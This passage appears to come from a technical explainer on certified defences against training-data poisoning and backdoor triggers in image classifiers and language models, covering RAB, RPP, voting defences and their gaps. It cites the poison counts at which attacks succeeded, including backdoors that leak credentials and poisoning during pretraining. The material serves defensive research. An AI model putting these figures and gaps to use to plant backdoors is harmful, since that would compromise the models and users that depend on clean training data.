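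More noise raises the limit but also obscures the images. In a 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 1, *RPP* reports a certified accuracy of 41.5% for RAB against a trigger of size 0.1 in 2% of the training images. Spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, that trigger would change each colour value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale.

Even that figure looks too high. If the 2% were 1,000 of the full 50,000 images, the inequality would require more than 99.9% of the models to agree. Confirming that would take thousands of models, so the test probably used fewer images or a looser calculation.

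The guarantee also doesn't cover changed labels, because it compares the poisoned training set with one that has no triggers but the same wrong labels. If the attacker relabels a horse as "bird", RAB limits the effect of the trigger on the horse but not the effect of the wrong label. Like DPA, RAB doesn't help if the trigger fools models that never saw it in training.

Weber and colleagues say a limitation of their method is that it requires training many models. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input from the most similar training samples, they found an exact calculation that avoids this training. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), another early attempt to use smoothing against backdoors, concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

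### Catching triggers that are large enough

RPP uses noise to find poisoned samples before the final training. It is also meant for datasets in which some classes have far more images than others. The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, then adds noise to each image and measures how much the model's probabilities change:

ΔP(x) = average over the noise of the largest change in any class probability.

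Backdoor triggers usually survive some noise, so poisoned images tend to have a small ΔP. The defender calculates ΔP for about 100 clean images, sets a threshold so that roughly 5% of them fall below it, and flags every training image whose ΔP is below the threshold.

The paper states that the method is certain to detect a trigger if

‖δ‖₂ ≥ R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here p is the probability that the model gives the target class for the triggered image, and q is an upper bound on how often it picks that class for the original image with noise added. The method uses the detection threshold as ζ, an upper bound on the triggered image's ΔP. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the radius R is about 1.26.

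The result rests on several assumptions:

- The preliminary model has learned the backdoor.
- The clean images come from the same distribution as the training data.
- Noise lowers the target class's probability on triggered images. This held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned images tested.

However, the proof doesn't establish the stated guarantee. It shows that noise must change a triggered image's probabilities by at least a certain amount, and that this minimum shrinks as the trigger grows. An image stable enough for the method to flag must therefore have a trigger of size at least R. The guarantee is the converse, that the method flags every trigger of size at least R, which doesn't follow because the actual change can be much larger than the minimum.

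The experiments suggest that RPP is a good but imperfect detector. In the main test, with a chessboard-patterned trigger of ℓ2 size 0.8 or more, it caught between 84.5% and 100% of the poisoned images, depending on the dataset and how unbalanced the classes were. It also flagged up to 31% of the clean images, although the theoretical limit is 6%. In a separate check on held-out clean images, the rate stayed below 6%, so the excess may come from differences between the clean images used to set the threshold and the training images being inspected. RPP did worse in some other tests with triggers larger than 0.8. For example, it caught only 73% of the poisoned images on MNIST with balanced classes and a trigger of size 6.

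Attackers can't easily avoid detection by using a fainter trigger, because the attack then tends to succeed less often. With 0.3% of MNIST poisoned, nine attacks with triggers smaller than 0.8 had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 14% to 55%. Larger triggers can also have a low ASR, so 0.8 isn't a natural dividing line. In the MNIST test with balanced classes, the ASR was only 39% at a size of 4 and rose to 91% at a size of 8.

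An attacker can also make up for a faint trigger by poisoning more samples. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, triggers smaller than 0.8 had an attack success rate above 90%. RPP still detected 99.7% of the poisoned images when the classes were balanced, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

RPP needs far less computation than RAB. On one data-centre GPU, the preliminary model for CIFAR-10 took less than ten minutes to train. Checking each image took about 0.016 seconds, or under 15 minutes for the whole training set.

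### Certificates for generated text

DPA doesn't carry over directly to language models. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a certificate for the tenth token no longer holds if the attacker can change the third. Voting on whole answers avoids this problem, but the models may all phrase the answer differently, and then no answer gets many votes.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, trained 20 models, each on a different part of a human preference dataset, and had them vote on every token. With plain DPA, one poisoned sample could not change the first token for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine poisoned samples, that share fell to between 10% and 46%, but Run-Off Election raised it to between 42% and 62%. Even with Run-Off Election, the guaranteed stretch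 of text averaged only about eight tokens against one poisoned sample and about one token against nine.

The guarantees were much larger when the defender only had to rule out particular wrong outputs. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of calls to software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about 1 billion parameters on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the copies' vote pick a different valid call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies in turn on one GPU raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though enough GPUs in parallel could bring it back down.

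Voting can also help well beyond the certified budget. In another experiment, the attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 parts. The attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model but in less than 6% against the vote.

### Certified counts and successful attacks

The certified counts are sometimes higher than the counts at which real attacks have worked:

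| Setting | Certified for the median test input | Counts at which attacks worked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 50,000 (2020) | 75 of 50,000 |
| MNIST | 509 of 60,000 (2020) | 160 to 200 of 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Fine-tuning a language model | 249 of 50,000 (2026) | 50 to 90 for switching language, at least 750 for leaking credentials |

On CIFAR-10, the certificate guarantees safety against about one-eighth as many poisoned images as the attack uses, or about a quarter if the doubling from stronger random edits applies to the median image. On MNIST, it covers more images than Li and Liu needed, although their training sets were smaller. Nobody has ruled out a ten-image attack on CIFAR-10 for half of the test images, but such an attack might still fail.

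The fine-tuning figures are harder to compare because they come from different tasks and models. The certified counts in all three rows are for ordinary test inputs. Classifiers may agree less on an image or prompt that contains a trigger, which would shrink the margin. Ghitu and Wicker describe triggered backdoors as an open challenge for their framework.

### The obstacle in pretraining

Fine-tuning suits a voting defence because a pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs and can learn a task from few examples. In the tool experiment, 100 examples were enough for each copy, so n in the Lethal Dose Conjecture is small. But all 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in every copy, and the vote would not protect against it.

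To protect pretraining itself, a defender would have to train many models from scratch on separate text. Tolerating the 250 poisoned documents that worked for Souly and colleagues would take at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens behind their largest model would give each one about 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Keeping every model at the original 13 billion parameters would take 500 times the computing power and about 130 trillion tokens.

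Smoothing has a different problem, because its guarantees depend on a norm and text has no natural one. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does apply smoothing to language models with a poisoned pretraining corpus, but it considers an attacker who wants one fixed output whenever the trigger appears. This doesn't cover an agent that writes a different harmful command for each task.
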